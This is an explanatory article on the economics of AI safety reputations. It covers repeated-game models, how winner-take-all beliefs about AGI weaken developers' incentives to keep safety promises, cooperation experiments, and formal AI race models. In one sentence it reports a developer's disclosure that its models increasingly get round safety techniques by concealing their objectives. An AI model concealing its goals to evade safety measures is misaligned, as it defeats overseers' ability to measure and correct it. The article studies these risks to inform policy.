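# Winner-take-all beliefs about AGI and the value of a safety reputation

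## Why would an AI company protect a reputation for safety?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. They make safety promises, for example that they test models for dangerous abilities before release or will hold back a model that fails. Buyers can check very little of this. A bank that licenses a model can measure how often its answers are wrong, but cannot see how many weeks the developer spent looking for hidden faults or which staff warnings the developer overrode.

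Buyers therefore go by past conduct. A developer's *safety reputation* is how careful customers, staff, investors and governments expect it to be, based on what it has done so far. A trusted company can charge more and keep its customers longer. The extra profit it earns each year from that trust is its *reputational rent* (economists use "rent" to mean income beyond what would keep a business going). A developer may still be tempted to *cut corners*, which means spending less time, money or computing power on safety than it promised. If the public catches it doing so, a company that expects to sell AI for decades could lose many years of that extra profit. This risk may matter less to a company whose leaders expect a single decisive prize within a few years.

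### Reputation as a repeated game

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, explained why a seller would protect a reputation for quality. They imagined a market in which no court enforces a promise of quality and managers care only about wealth. Buyers cannot judge quality before they pay, but a cheated buyer tells all the others, and none of them ever again pays that seller for quality they cannot check in advance.

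Klein and Leffler showed that such perfect gossip is not enough to keep sellers honest. At the ordinary competitive price, which just covers the cost of good work, an honest firm earns nothing extra on its future sales. Losing those sales costs it nothing, so it cheats. Sellers keep their word only if the price includes a premium that, added up over all future sales and discounted to the present, exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler liken this premium to "protection money" that buyers pay for honest service.

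*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) treats reputation as an asset that a firm has to build. The price premium on high-quality products repays the firm for building its reputation and removes the temptation to lower quality and keep the savings until buyers notice.

Game theorists call this kind of situation a repeated game: the same parties meet again and again, and each can answer today's conduct tomorrow. A simple version for an AI company needs three quantities. R is the reputational rent, c is what cutting corners saves each year, and δ, the discount factor, is the present value of a dollar that arrives a year from now. Suppose a developer cuts corners, the public finds out after one year, and trust never comes back. The developer stays in business as an ordinary, untrusted seller and goes on saving c every year. Its savings begin this year and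 its losses begin next year, and from then on the two streams run side by side for ever. The comparison therefore comes down to one year's saving against one year's rent, discounted once. The developer stays careful if

δR ≥ c

Take a rent of $5bn a year, a saving of $2bn a year and a discount factor of 0.9. The left side is $4.5bn and the right side $2bn, so care wins comfortably. Over the company's whole future the gap looks like this:

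| | This year | Every later year | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays careful | $5bn | $5bn | $50bn |
| Cuts corners | $7bn | $2bn | $25bn |

These numbers are illustrative and do not estimate any real company's R or c. The test is also stricter than the one in Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), the working-paper version of the same theory. In Shapiro's model, a company that cheats saves once and then leaves the market, so with these figures it would save $2bn and lose $45bn in rent. A company that stays in the market and keeps saving is harder to deter.

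### What the result needs

A firm has reason to protect its reputation only if its future is long, or at least open-ended. Klein and Leffler point out that if everyone knows the date of a firm's last sale, the firm will cheat on that sale because it has no later sales to lose. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay the premium. The same reasoning then applies to the sale before it, and to each earlier one, so buyers never pay the premium at all. An uncertain end need not have this effect. In the worked example, cutting corners would be profitable only if the developer valued next year's dollar at less than 40 cents. A firm that expects rising demand also has more to lose later, so a smaller premium is enough to keep it honest today. This gives AI companies more reason to be careful, for as long as they expect to keep growing as ordinary businesses.

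Reputation also deters a breach only if somebody notices it. Shapiro gives "safety features" as an example of a quality that buyers find hard to judge even after buying the product, and shows that the premium needed to keep a seller honest rises when detection is slow or customers are slow to change their minds. In the example above, a developer would still do better by being careful if it could hide its conduct for eight years, but not if it could do so for nine. If the rent were $3bn instead of $5bn, four years of secrecy would be enough to make cutting corners the better choice.

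In *Reputation and Product Quality*, Rogerson (1983) found that better firms end up with more customers even when buyers judge quality imperfectly after use, because fewer customers leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. This works for faults that turn up in daily use, but much less well for a fault that appears only once, in a disaster.

A company cannot lose trust over a safety lapse that nobody detects, and lapses in AI can be hard to detect. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, compare the buyer of an AI system to an airline passenger, who cannot evaluate the aircraft's software. Accidents would reveal something about a system's safety, but they might be irreversible. They add that developers themselves may misjudge how risky a system is. Anthropic has since conceded something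 similar. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports the company's warning to investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline as a result".

Finally, the rent has to be large enough to be worth protecting. With c at $2bn, the developer in the example stops being careful once R falls below about $2.2bn. Rents shrink when buyers see rival products as interchangeable and choose on price, as in Klein and Leffler's competitive market. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, raised the possibility that cheap models from the chipmaker Nvidia could push down Anthropic's prices, and said investors should ask whether "trusted performance"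 can still set the company apart.

### Who can reward or punish a developer

Business customers matter most to some developers. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, reported that enterprises made up about 80% of Anthropic's business and that more than 1,000 customers each paid over $1 million a year. Customers of this size can run their own tests and write conditions into contracts, but they mostly worry about problems they can see. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a survey of 820 decision makers in the first half of 2026, in which 55% named reliability and false answers as their top difficulty in adopting generative AI and 53% pointed to privacy and security. Developers have a strong commercial reason to address these concerns. The survey is weaker evidence that customers would pay for precautions against rare and extreme dangers.

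Consumers can stop using a chatbot in a minute, but they know the least about the company's safety because they see only the chatbot's answers and whatever reaches the news.

Staff and recruits are in nearly the opposite position, because each has little financial weight but people inside the company can watch it make decisions. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* recounts that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a public warning that frontier developers are "gambling with our lives". According to the newsletter The State of AI, the researcher, Coxon, had joined earlier that year because of Anthropic's safety reputation, and described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect while competitors keep advancing. So the reputation had attracted a recruit who then used inside knowledge to damage it. Detection is supposed to work this way, although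 it depends on someone being willing to quit.

In October 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the disclosure document that a US company must file before it first sells shares to the public. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Anthropic's legal form, a public benefit corporation whose directors must weigh the public interest alongside profit, as "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety. Anthropic also told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). Such statements are more credible than a blog post because they carry legal liability.

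It is less clear that investors reward care. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, says that the filing tries to make Anthropic sound like a normal company, playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If that is right, Anthropic expects too much caution to put shareholders off. Outside safety ratings have had no visible effect on investors. The newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, while the company's valuation rose by hundreds of billions of dollars. Valuations rise for many reasons, above all growing sales, so this shows only that any penalty was too small to notice.

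Governments are both customers and regulators, and they can demand information that nobody else gets. They can also change a company's incentives directly. In Shapiro's model, a higher legal minimum for quality reduces what a firm can gain by cheating. Askell and colleagues think outside rules and liability are the most likely reason drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not race each other to the bottom on safety. But governments do not always reward restraint, and conduct that raises a developer's standing with one audience can lower it with another. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk. The courts have so far split on that designation. Nolan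 reports that Anthropic warned the dispute could cause it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.

A failure would also hurt many people outside these groups. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver who chose it. A company's rent reflects harm to outsiders only to the extent that customers, courts or governments make the company pay for it, and none of them could do so for a large enough catastrophe. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover one. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. A developer can therefore satisfy δR ≥ c and keep every promise it made, but still have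 promised less than the public would want.

### The objection and the reply

One objection is that this argument assumes a company expects to keep competing for customers as usual. Many people in AI expect the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work as well as people, or transformative AI, which would change the economy as much as industrialisation did. Suppose a developer's leaders believe that the race to build it is winner-take-all, so that the first company to succeed will get nearly all the value. A better chance of being first could then be worth more to them than all the future rent from a reputation for safety, if the prize is large enough and cutting corners makes them faster. The threat of punishment would also deter them less. Askell and colleagues observe that a sudden leap in capability could let one company undermine its competitors,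 and that the value of such a leap would depend little on market feedback. Even without a leap, very fast progress could make development more like a game that companies play once than one they repeat. This resembles Klein and Leffler's last sale, after which a company has no customers left to lose. The belief can weaken the incentive to protect a reputation even if it is false, because leaders act on what they expect.

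The winner-take-all belief may be wrong, because AI development could turn out to be a perpetual race in which developers keep overtaking one another and none wins for good. Askell and colleagues, who set out to analyse the more pessimistic cases, assume a first-mover advantage but acknowledge that this assumption may be false. Later companies can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes in the market and wait until the rules are clearer, and in other industries these benefits have often outweighed those of being first. In a perpetual race, a company that cut corners would still have to deal with customers, recruits and governments that remembered it, so a reputation for safety would still matter. Rivals who expect to meet again also find it easier to cooperate on safety. But a perpetual race still rewards speed, especially when the leaders are close together, so the pressure to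 hurry would remain.

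## How large must the prize be to outweigh a safety reputation?

The condition δR ≥ c applies to a company that expects to keep selling AI indefinitely. To add a winner-take-all race, suppose that each year some developer reaches transformative AI with probability h, the *arrival probability*. The winner collects a *prize*, V, which is the present value to the company, not to society, of arriving first. Every other developer gets nothing, and all reputational rents stop. If nobody arrives, the companies compete for another year on the same terms.

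A careful developer wins the race with probability p, and one that cuts corners wins with probability p + Δ, where Δ is its *gain in odds*. As in the basic case, the public finds out about the corner-cutting after one year and never trusts that developer again.

### Deriving the condition

The careful developer earns its rent R this year. Next year the race may end, which brings it V with probability p, or the race may continue and leave it exactly where it started. If W stands for the value of its whole future, then

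W = R + δ[hpV + (1 − h)W]

and solving for W gives

W = (R + δhpV) / (1 − δ(1 − h))

The developer that cuts corners collects the rent only once, before anyone finds out. It saves c every year until the race ends, and it has the better odds throughout. Its future is worth

R + (c + δh(p + Δ)V) / (1 − δ(1 − h))

Care pays if the first value is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ(1 − h) and cancelling what they share leaves

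δ(1 − h)R ≥ c + δhΔV

If h is zero, this is the basic condition again. A positive h changes both sides. The right side, the temptation to cut corners, grows because cutting corners saves c and also improves the chance of winning V. The left side, the value of a reputation, shrinks because the race is expected to end, and next year's rent arrives only if ordinary business continues. Economists often treat this second effect as part of the discount factor. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, notes that in an open-ended game the discount factor includes the players' belief about whether they will meet again.

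The starting odds p cancel out, so a front-runner and a laggard face the same condition, provided cutting corners would raise each one's chances by the same amount.

### A worked example

The earlier figures were a rent of $5bn a year, a saving of $2bn and a discount factor of 0.9. If there is also a 10% chance each year that the race ends, and cutting corners raises the chance of winning by five percentage points, the left side is 0.9 × 0.9 × $5bn, or $4.05bn, and the right side is $2bn plus 0.0045 times V. The two are equal when V is about $456bn, and above that the developer does better by cutting corners.

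A prize of $10 trillion adds $45bn to the right side, the temptation to cut corners, while the possible end of the race takes only $0.45bn off the left side. Trust would then have to be worth $58bn a year to keep the developer careful. Without a prize, the possible end of the race would make cutting corners profitable only if its yearly chance exceeded 56%.

The break-even prize moves a great deal with h and Δ:

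| Chance that the race ends each year | Δ = 0.1 points | Δ = 1 point | Δ = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $134 trillion | $13.4 trillion | $2.7 trillion |
| 10% | $22.8 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $456bn |
| 30% | $4.3 trillion | $426bn | $85bn |
| 50% | $556bn | $56bn | $11bn |

Like the other figures, these are illustrative. They show that a much smaller prize can tempt a developer whose leaders think the end is near. Those leaders don't need to be sure of the prize. If they think it has a one-in-twenty chance of being worth $10 trillion and is otherwise worth nothing, they value it at $500 billion, which is above the break-even point in the main example.

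Slow detection lowers the prize needed to outweigh a safety reputation, because the race may end before the public finds out. If exposure takes two years instead of one, the break-even prize falls from $456bn to about $285bn. Quadrupling the rent to $20bn a year raises the break-even prize to about $3.2 trillion, which is still less than the largest prizes.

The saving c matters less as the prize grows. Even if cutting corners saved no money, the developer in the example would do it for any prize above $900bn. So safety work that delays a release, such as a long round of testing, is most at risk, while work that adds expense but no delay is much easier to keep.

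### What Δ depends on

The prize V and the gain in odds Δ enter the condition only as a product, so doubling either has the same effect. With a $10 trillion prize, the expected gain from cutting corners outweighs the safety reputation once Δ exceeds about 0.23 percentage points. Even an enormous prize gives a company no reason to cut corners if doing so does not help it win, though arguments about racing tend to focus on the size of the prize.

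How much time a gain of that size takes depends on how close the race is. Suppose two developers are evenly matched, and either is equally likely to finish first by any margin up to a year. Arriving a month sooner then adds about four percentage points to a developer's odds, so five points correspond to about five weeks and 0.23 points to less than two days. But if one developer is two years ahead, saving five weeks barely changes the odds, and Δ is close to zero for both. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory.

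Δ can also be negative, because it measures the net effect on the odds and a company that loses trust may lose things it needs to win. Researchers who joined because of its safety reputation may leave, business customers may take away revenue that would have paid for computing power, and a government may refuse permission to build a data centre or release a model. If these losses slow the company by more than the skipped safety work speeds it up, a larger prize strengthens the case for care. With a $10 trillion prize, a Δ of −0.22 points would keep a developer careful even if trust brought no extra profit. The $5bn rent therefore changes the decision only if Δ is between about −0.22 and +0.23 points.

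No company can estimate its odds that finely. Its leaders will go by a general view of whether care helps or hinders them, and that view can shift with how long they expect the race to last. Cutting corners saves time at once, while recruits and customers leave only after the company is caught. Suppose that cutting corners raises a company's odds of winning by five points if the race ends in the first year and lowers them by one point if it ends in any later year. If the race has a 20% chance of ending each year, the early gain slightly outweighs the later losses. At 10% a year, the losses outweigh the gain. Two companies could agree on everything else about trust and speed and still reach opposite conclusions because one expected transformative AI sooner.

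Trust does not always bring permission, however. Anthropic lost federal business in 2026 because it refused certain military uses, so some forms of restraint can lose a developer both revenue and official goodwill. Whether Δ is positive may depend on which precaution a company might drop and who would notice.

### A catastrophe that destroys the prize

The calculation so far assumes that the winner always collects V. But a developer that wins by neglecting safety might lose control of its system or cause a disaster large enough to wipe out its profits. Let q be the extra chance of this from neglecting safety. The gain in the chance of winning, Δ, then becomes (p + Δ)(1 − q) − p, the gain in the chance of both winning and collecting the prize.

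Consider a developer that starts with a 25% chance of winning and has a Δ of 5 points. An extra 5% risk of catastrophe cuts its effective gain to 3.5 points and raises the break-even prize from $456bn to about $651bn. If the extra risk is one in six, the gain falls to zero.

Starting odds now matter, because a company that is likely to win anyway has more to lose. A front-runner with 60% odds gains nothing from the same five points once the extra risk reaches about 8%. A laggard that could raise its odds from 5% to 10% would still gain at any extra risk below 50%. This calculation counts only the company's own lost profits, so it is a poor guide to how much risk anyone should accept. But it suggests that fear of catastrophe restrains trailing developers least, and that it doesn't restrain developers whose leaders think the risk is small.

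### Booms and price wars

Economists had already studied a similar imbalance in price-fixing. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) examines rival firms that keep prices high without a formal agreement. Each firm avoids undercutting the others because it expects them to retaliate. The paper finds that this restraint is often hardest to maintain when demand is high.

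In the 1984 working paper *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, a firm that slightly undercuts its rivals takes the whole market, so its gain depends on demand today. Its punishment is the loss of future profits, which depends on average demand in later years. Suppose three firms each earn $10m in an ordinary year, and the punishment would cost a firm $40m. Undercutting would bring a firm an extra $20m, so it holds back. In a boom year, each could earn $25m at the high price, and the gain from undercutting rises to $50m, which is more than the punishment. The firms respond by lowering their prices until each earns only $20m, because undercutting would then gain a firm no more than the $40m it would lose.

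A large prize acts like a temporary boom in this model, since it raises what a company can gain now without raising what it can lose later. This is consistent with Klein and Leffler's point that expected growth makes firms more honest, because growth still to come raises what a firm can lose later. Unlike companies racing for transformative AI, Rotemberg and Saloner's firms still have to deal with one another after a boom, and they can keep some restraint by settling for less. The comparable move for AI companies would be to make weaker safety promises that they would still have reason to keep.

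The evidence for price wars in booms is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner pointed to American railways in the 1880s, carmakers in the 1950s and the price of cement as evidence. A later study of manufacturing, *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. But prices in high-margin industries tended to move against the business cycle more than prices elsewhere, as the model predicts.

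### When players know the last round

The model of the race has no fixed end date, which matters because a known end date can undermine cooperation. Game theorists usually study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Honest selling breaks down in the same way in Klein and Leffler's market when everyone knows the date of a firm's final sale.

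Small doubts can disrupt this unravelling. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982), one player thinks there is a small chance that the other always answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. If the other player is in fact selfish, it has reason to imitate that type, because a single defection would reveal its selfishness. The paper proves that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that does not grow with the length of the game. In a long enough game, and in the equilibria that are best for the players, they cooperate until near the end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from shared knowledge of the number of rounds also makes cooperation possible.

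Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so a safety reputation need not unravel years in advance. But it could unravel once leaders start to think that arrival is close. As h approaches 100%, the left side of the condition approaches zero, and only a negative Δ can keep the developer careful.

### What happens in the laboratory

Experiments support the idea that people cooperate more when they expect to meet again. Dal Bó had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play prisoner's dilemmas for money. In some sessions, the roll of a four-sided die after each round decided whether a pair would continue. Once the students had some practice, they cooperated 9% of the time in single-round games, about 27% when the chance of another round was one half, and about 38% when it was three quarters.

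Dal Bó had other students play games of a fixed length, equal to the average length of the open-ended ones. In the fourth round, students who knew it was the last cooperated 10.6% of the time, compared with 34.6% for those who might have to go on. Both groups had already played three rounds, so the difference came from the prospect of further rounds.

A survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, confirms the pattern over many experiments. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers and 2,415 participants and estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game with a given chance of continuing:

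| | 10.5% chance of another round | 89.5% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 81% |

The effect is large only after players have had practice. Frontier developers will run this race once, so the beginners' modest response may better predict how they will behave, although company leaders have far more at stake than students do and more time to think. Experience also helps people judge one another. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel found in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* that players generally predicted each other's choices accurately. But nobody has yet seen a race to transformative AI end, and leaders have no comparable record from which to estimate h or Δ.

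Dal Bó and Fréchette also found that people often failed to cooperate even when the theoretical condition for cooperation was met. By the seventh game, people cooperated in the first round 14% of the time where the theory ruled cooperation out and 49% of the time where it was possible. They cooperated less when they stood to lose more by cooperating with someone who defected, even though that loss is not part of the basic condition. Cooperation rates were high only when cooperating was worthwhile even for a player with serious doubts about the other. An AI company that fears its rivals are cutting corners may likewise stay careful only if the rent is well above the minimum the formula requires.

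As expected, players cooperate less when they know a game is about to end, but this effect builds slowly. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had students play up to 30 games of fixed length. In the eight-round games with the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, experienced players cooperated 88% of the time in the first round and 3% in the last. With practice they began to defect earlier, since someone who expects a partner to defect in round five does best to defect in round four. Even so, after 30 games most of them still started by cooperating. If AI developers behaved this way, they could keep their safety promises for years and abandon them quickly once they thought the race was nearly over.

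## What do formal models of an AI race add?

The condition δ(1 − h)R ≥ c + δhΔV describes a single company and treats Δ, its gain in odds from cutting corners, as fixed. In a real race, Δ depends on what rivals do, and they are making the same calculation. Formal models of an AI race include the rivals' choices too. The solution is usually a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no company could gain by changing only its own.

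The models described here leave out revenue from customers, so a company has no profits from its reputation to protect. It takes care mainly because it fears a catastrophe that would destroy the prize. The models therefore cannot measure the value of a safety reputation, but they show which features of a race make companies more tempted to neglect safety.

### Giving up safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that several later ones extend. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so skipping precautions raises its score. The team with the highest score builds the first transformative AI.

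The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster and every team gets nothing. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. Between companies, e can represent the *prize gap*, how much more the first to arrive gets than a close follower.

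Suppose that N teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and all choose the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ is the gap between the lowest and highest possible capability. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to that team. But it would have won one time in N anyway, and in those cases the extra risk costs it ε/N. The gain and the cost balance when

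s = μ / (eN)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when the prize gap is wide, when they have many rivals, and when skipping precautions can easily make up for a lack of capability.

If μ is 1, a team that takes every precaution gives up as much speed as separates the best possible team from the worst. The model then gives these chances of disaster:

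| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

The right-hand column is higher because a leading team that can see its rivals takes only the precautions its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. A team far ahead can be fully safe, but one barely ahead takes almost no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, because on average the teams would be safer if they knew less.

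That result depends on the rule that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery, Park and Trager examine this rule in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an early draft of *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They define the decisiveness of a race as the extent to which a small lead improves the odds of winning, and treat the original model as the case of infinite decisiveness. They argue that real technology races involve more luck, because nobody knows in advance which line of research will work.

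When luck matters more, skipping a precaution does less to improve a team's odds of winning, so teams generally take more care. In that case, public information can make a race safer, because teams that learn they are far apart ease off and only those that learn they are close race harder. Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the losers' systems are dangerous too, the overall risk rises, partly because trailing teams tend to be the least careful and partly because each team relies on the others' precautions.

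### Sharing the prize

If coming second pays well, a company has less to gain by cutting corners. In the table, halving the prize gap between two teams that know nothing about each other's capability lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to zero. But a good second prize may also attract more competitors, because a weak company has more reason to pay for expensive research if it could make money by finishing second.

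One proposal for sharing the prize is a windfall clause, in which developers promise in advance to give away a large part of any extremely large profits. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such a promise to Armstrong's model. The winner donates a fraction τ of its prize to good causes. Companies value these donations to some extent whoever makes them, so a loser gets something from the winner's success. A second quantity, d, measures how far a donation falls short of keeping the money, from 0 (just as good) to 1 (worthless to the company). The clause multiplies the prize gap by

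(1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

Suppose two companies know each other's capability, the prize gap is 0.8 and the lead is 0.3. Without a clause, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. If both have promised half the prize and d is 0.4, the effective gap falls to 0.5 and the leader's safety level rises to 60%. The winner keeps less of its prize but is much more likely to get one, so its expected payoff rises from 0.375 to 0.48. The loser's rises from 0.075 to 0.24.

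Both companies in this example would want to sign. Bova and colleagues find the same in a wide range of cases, with the largest benefit from joining when the race is most dangerous. They suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor has signed, so that no company can benefit from the others' restraint without joining. They also find that companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. But for the clause to work, companies would have to believe beforehand that a winning rival would pay, and a company that had won might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts and keep the money.

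*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two countries in which the winner's advantage, W, can be anything from 0 to 1. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does. The paper argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. If they overestimate W, they may race when their own interests favour stopping.

### How much does arriving early have to matter?

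Gan (2026) tries to quantify the pressure to hurry in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable throughout this period. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

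In Gan's model, delay helps because it gives safety research more time, and a year of that research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. Delay also does harm because companies operate dangerous systems for longer before they know how to make them safe. The benefit is larger than the harm in Gan's main case.

A catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them have at stake. If no catastrophe occurs, every company keeps a business of equal value and one also wins a prize. In the main case, the prize is worth three times as much as that business, so the winner ends up with four times as much as each loser.

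In Gan's model, the first company to reach AGI doesn't always win. A parameter called contest sensitivity, κ (kappa), sets how much arriving early helps. Each month of lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by exp(κ). At κ = 0, the winner is chosen by chance and speed makes no difference. At a very high κ, the first company to arrive is almost certain to win, which makes the race winner-take-all. In the main case κ is 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. A company a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other then wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level.

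Gan then asks when a company would accept another month of delay. It does so only if the delay reduces the danger by enough, and the reduction it requires is its hurdle. A hurdle of 1% means that a month's delay by the whole industry must raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about a hundredth of its current value, for example from 50% to 50.5%. For a racing company the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

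where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a π of one half, the parts work out like this:

- **Waiting, r.** A payoff that arrives a month later is worth 0.25% less. If one rule bound all the companies, this would be the only cost of delay, because slowing everyone equally leaves each company's odds unchanged.
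- **Shared danger, which turns r into Nr.** One company's delay removes only a third of the danger that a delay by all three would remove, but the company bears its own cost of waiting in full. It therefore requires three times as much safety in return, or 0.75%.
- **The contest, κ(N − 1)π.** A month's lead raises a company's chance of winning the prize by about 1.7 percentage points, which makes its whole position 2.5% more valuable. The company again requires three times that in return, which adds 7.5%.

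The total is about 8.3%, or 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The table shows how this affects the speed and danger of the race, with κ varied in some rows:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same, κ halved | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| The same, κ doubled | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
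| The same, κ = 0 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The companies still complete the takeoff with the tiny shares in the last two rows because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months. If a common rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the best result would be a 30-month takeoff with a 47% chance of catastrophe.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not forecasts. Gan chose the value of κ at which three racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, as the scenario assumes, and did not measure it in any market. So the calibration cannot show that real companies race because of the prize. It shows that if they race this fast despite this much danger, impatience and shared risk are too weak to explain it.

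How much of the race the contest explains depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe. At a 75% chance, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it after companies have begun to count the full danger of their own research closes only 39%. The average is 65%, and it falls to 44% at a 25% chance of catastrophe. Below about 12%, impatience and shared risk alone would push companies past the assumed speed, so the model can explain the race without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, although those estimates do not assume a rapid takeoff.

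Gan also leaves customer revenue out of the companies' payoffs, even though customers use 45% of the computing power in the main case. Including revenue would give a company a reason to reserve computing power for customers, but it might also encourage faster progress, since that would give the company better products to sell. The overall effect on the results is therefore unclear.

Even so, κ helps to show how short a lead might outweigh a safety reputation. With the earlier figures of a $5bn rent and a $10 trillion prize, a gain in odds of about 0.23 percentage points was enough. At Gan's fitted κ, a company with two level rivals would gain that much from a lead of about four days. The contest is far from winner-take-all, since a company with a year's lead still loses 45% of the time. A prize can therefore put pressure on a company's promises even if the first to arrive isn't certain to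 win it.

### More rivals or a more exclusive prize

In formal models, each company generally races harder when more companies compete for the same exclusive prize. So the presence of many strong competitors doesn't mean that a market isn't winner-take-all, or that it puts less pressure on safety.

In Gan's main case, the hurdle for accepting delay is 5% with two companies, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Two companies would spend 11% of their computing power on capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four would spend 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% chance. Each additional company gives the others one more rival to take the prize from, and reduces the share of the total danger that any one company can remove by slowing down.

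Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model, in which companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more companies shifts resources towards speed and raises the chance of doom if AGI arrives. Giving companies more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make AGI safer when there are few competitors, because the companies spend part of the increase on safety.

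Adding competitors does not always make a race more dangerous. In Armstrong's model, more teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than skipping precautions. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Gan's result assumes that the total danger at a given speed stays the same as companies join. If each new company brings its own danger instead, each company may slow down as more join, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

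Making the prize less exclusive also reduces research and the risk of catastrophe. With three companies and κ unchanged, reducing the prize's share of the total value, π, from one half to one quarter cuts research from 50% of computing power to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Halving κ has exactly the same effect, because the hurdle depends only on the product of κ and π. A company feels less pressure if arriving early does little to decide who wins, or if the winner gets little more than the others.

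Gan considers the extreme case in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately. Any company's discovery then advances all of them equally, so none can get ahead and there is no race. Each company's research also increases their shared danger in the same proportion as it brings forward the date when they all reach AGI. The companies therefore slow to the pace they would have chosen under a common rule, however many there are.

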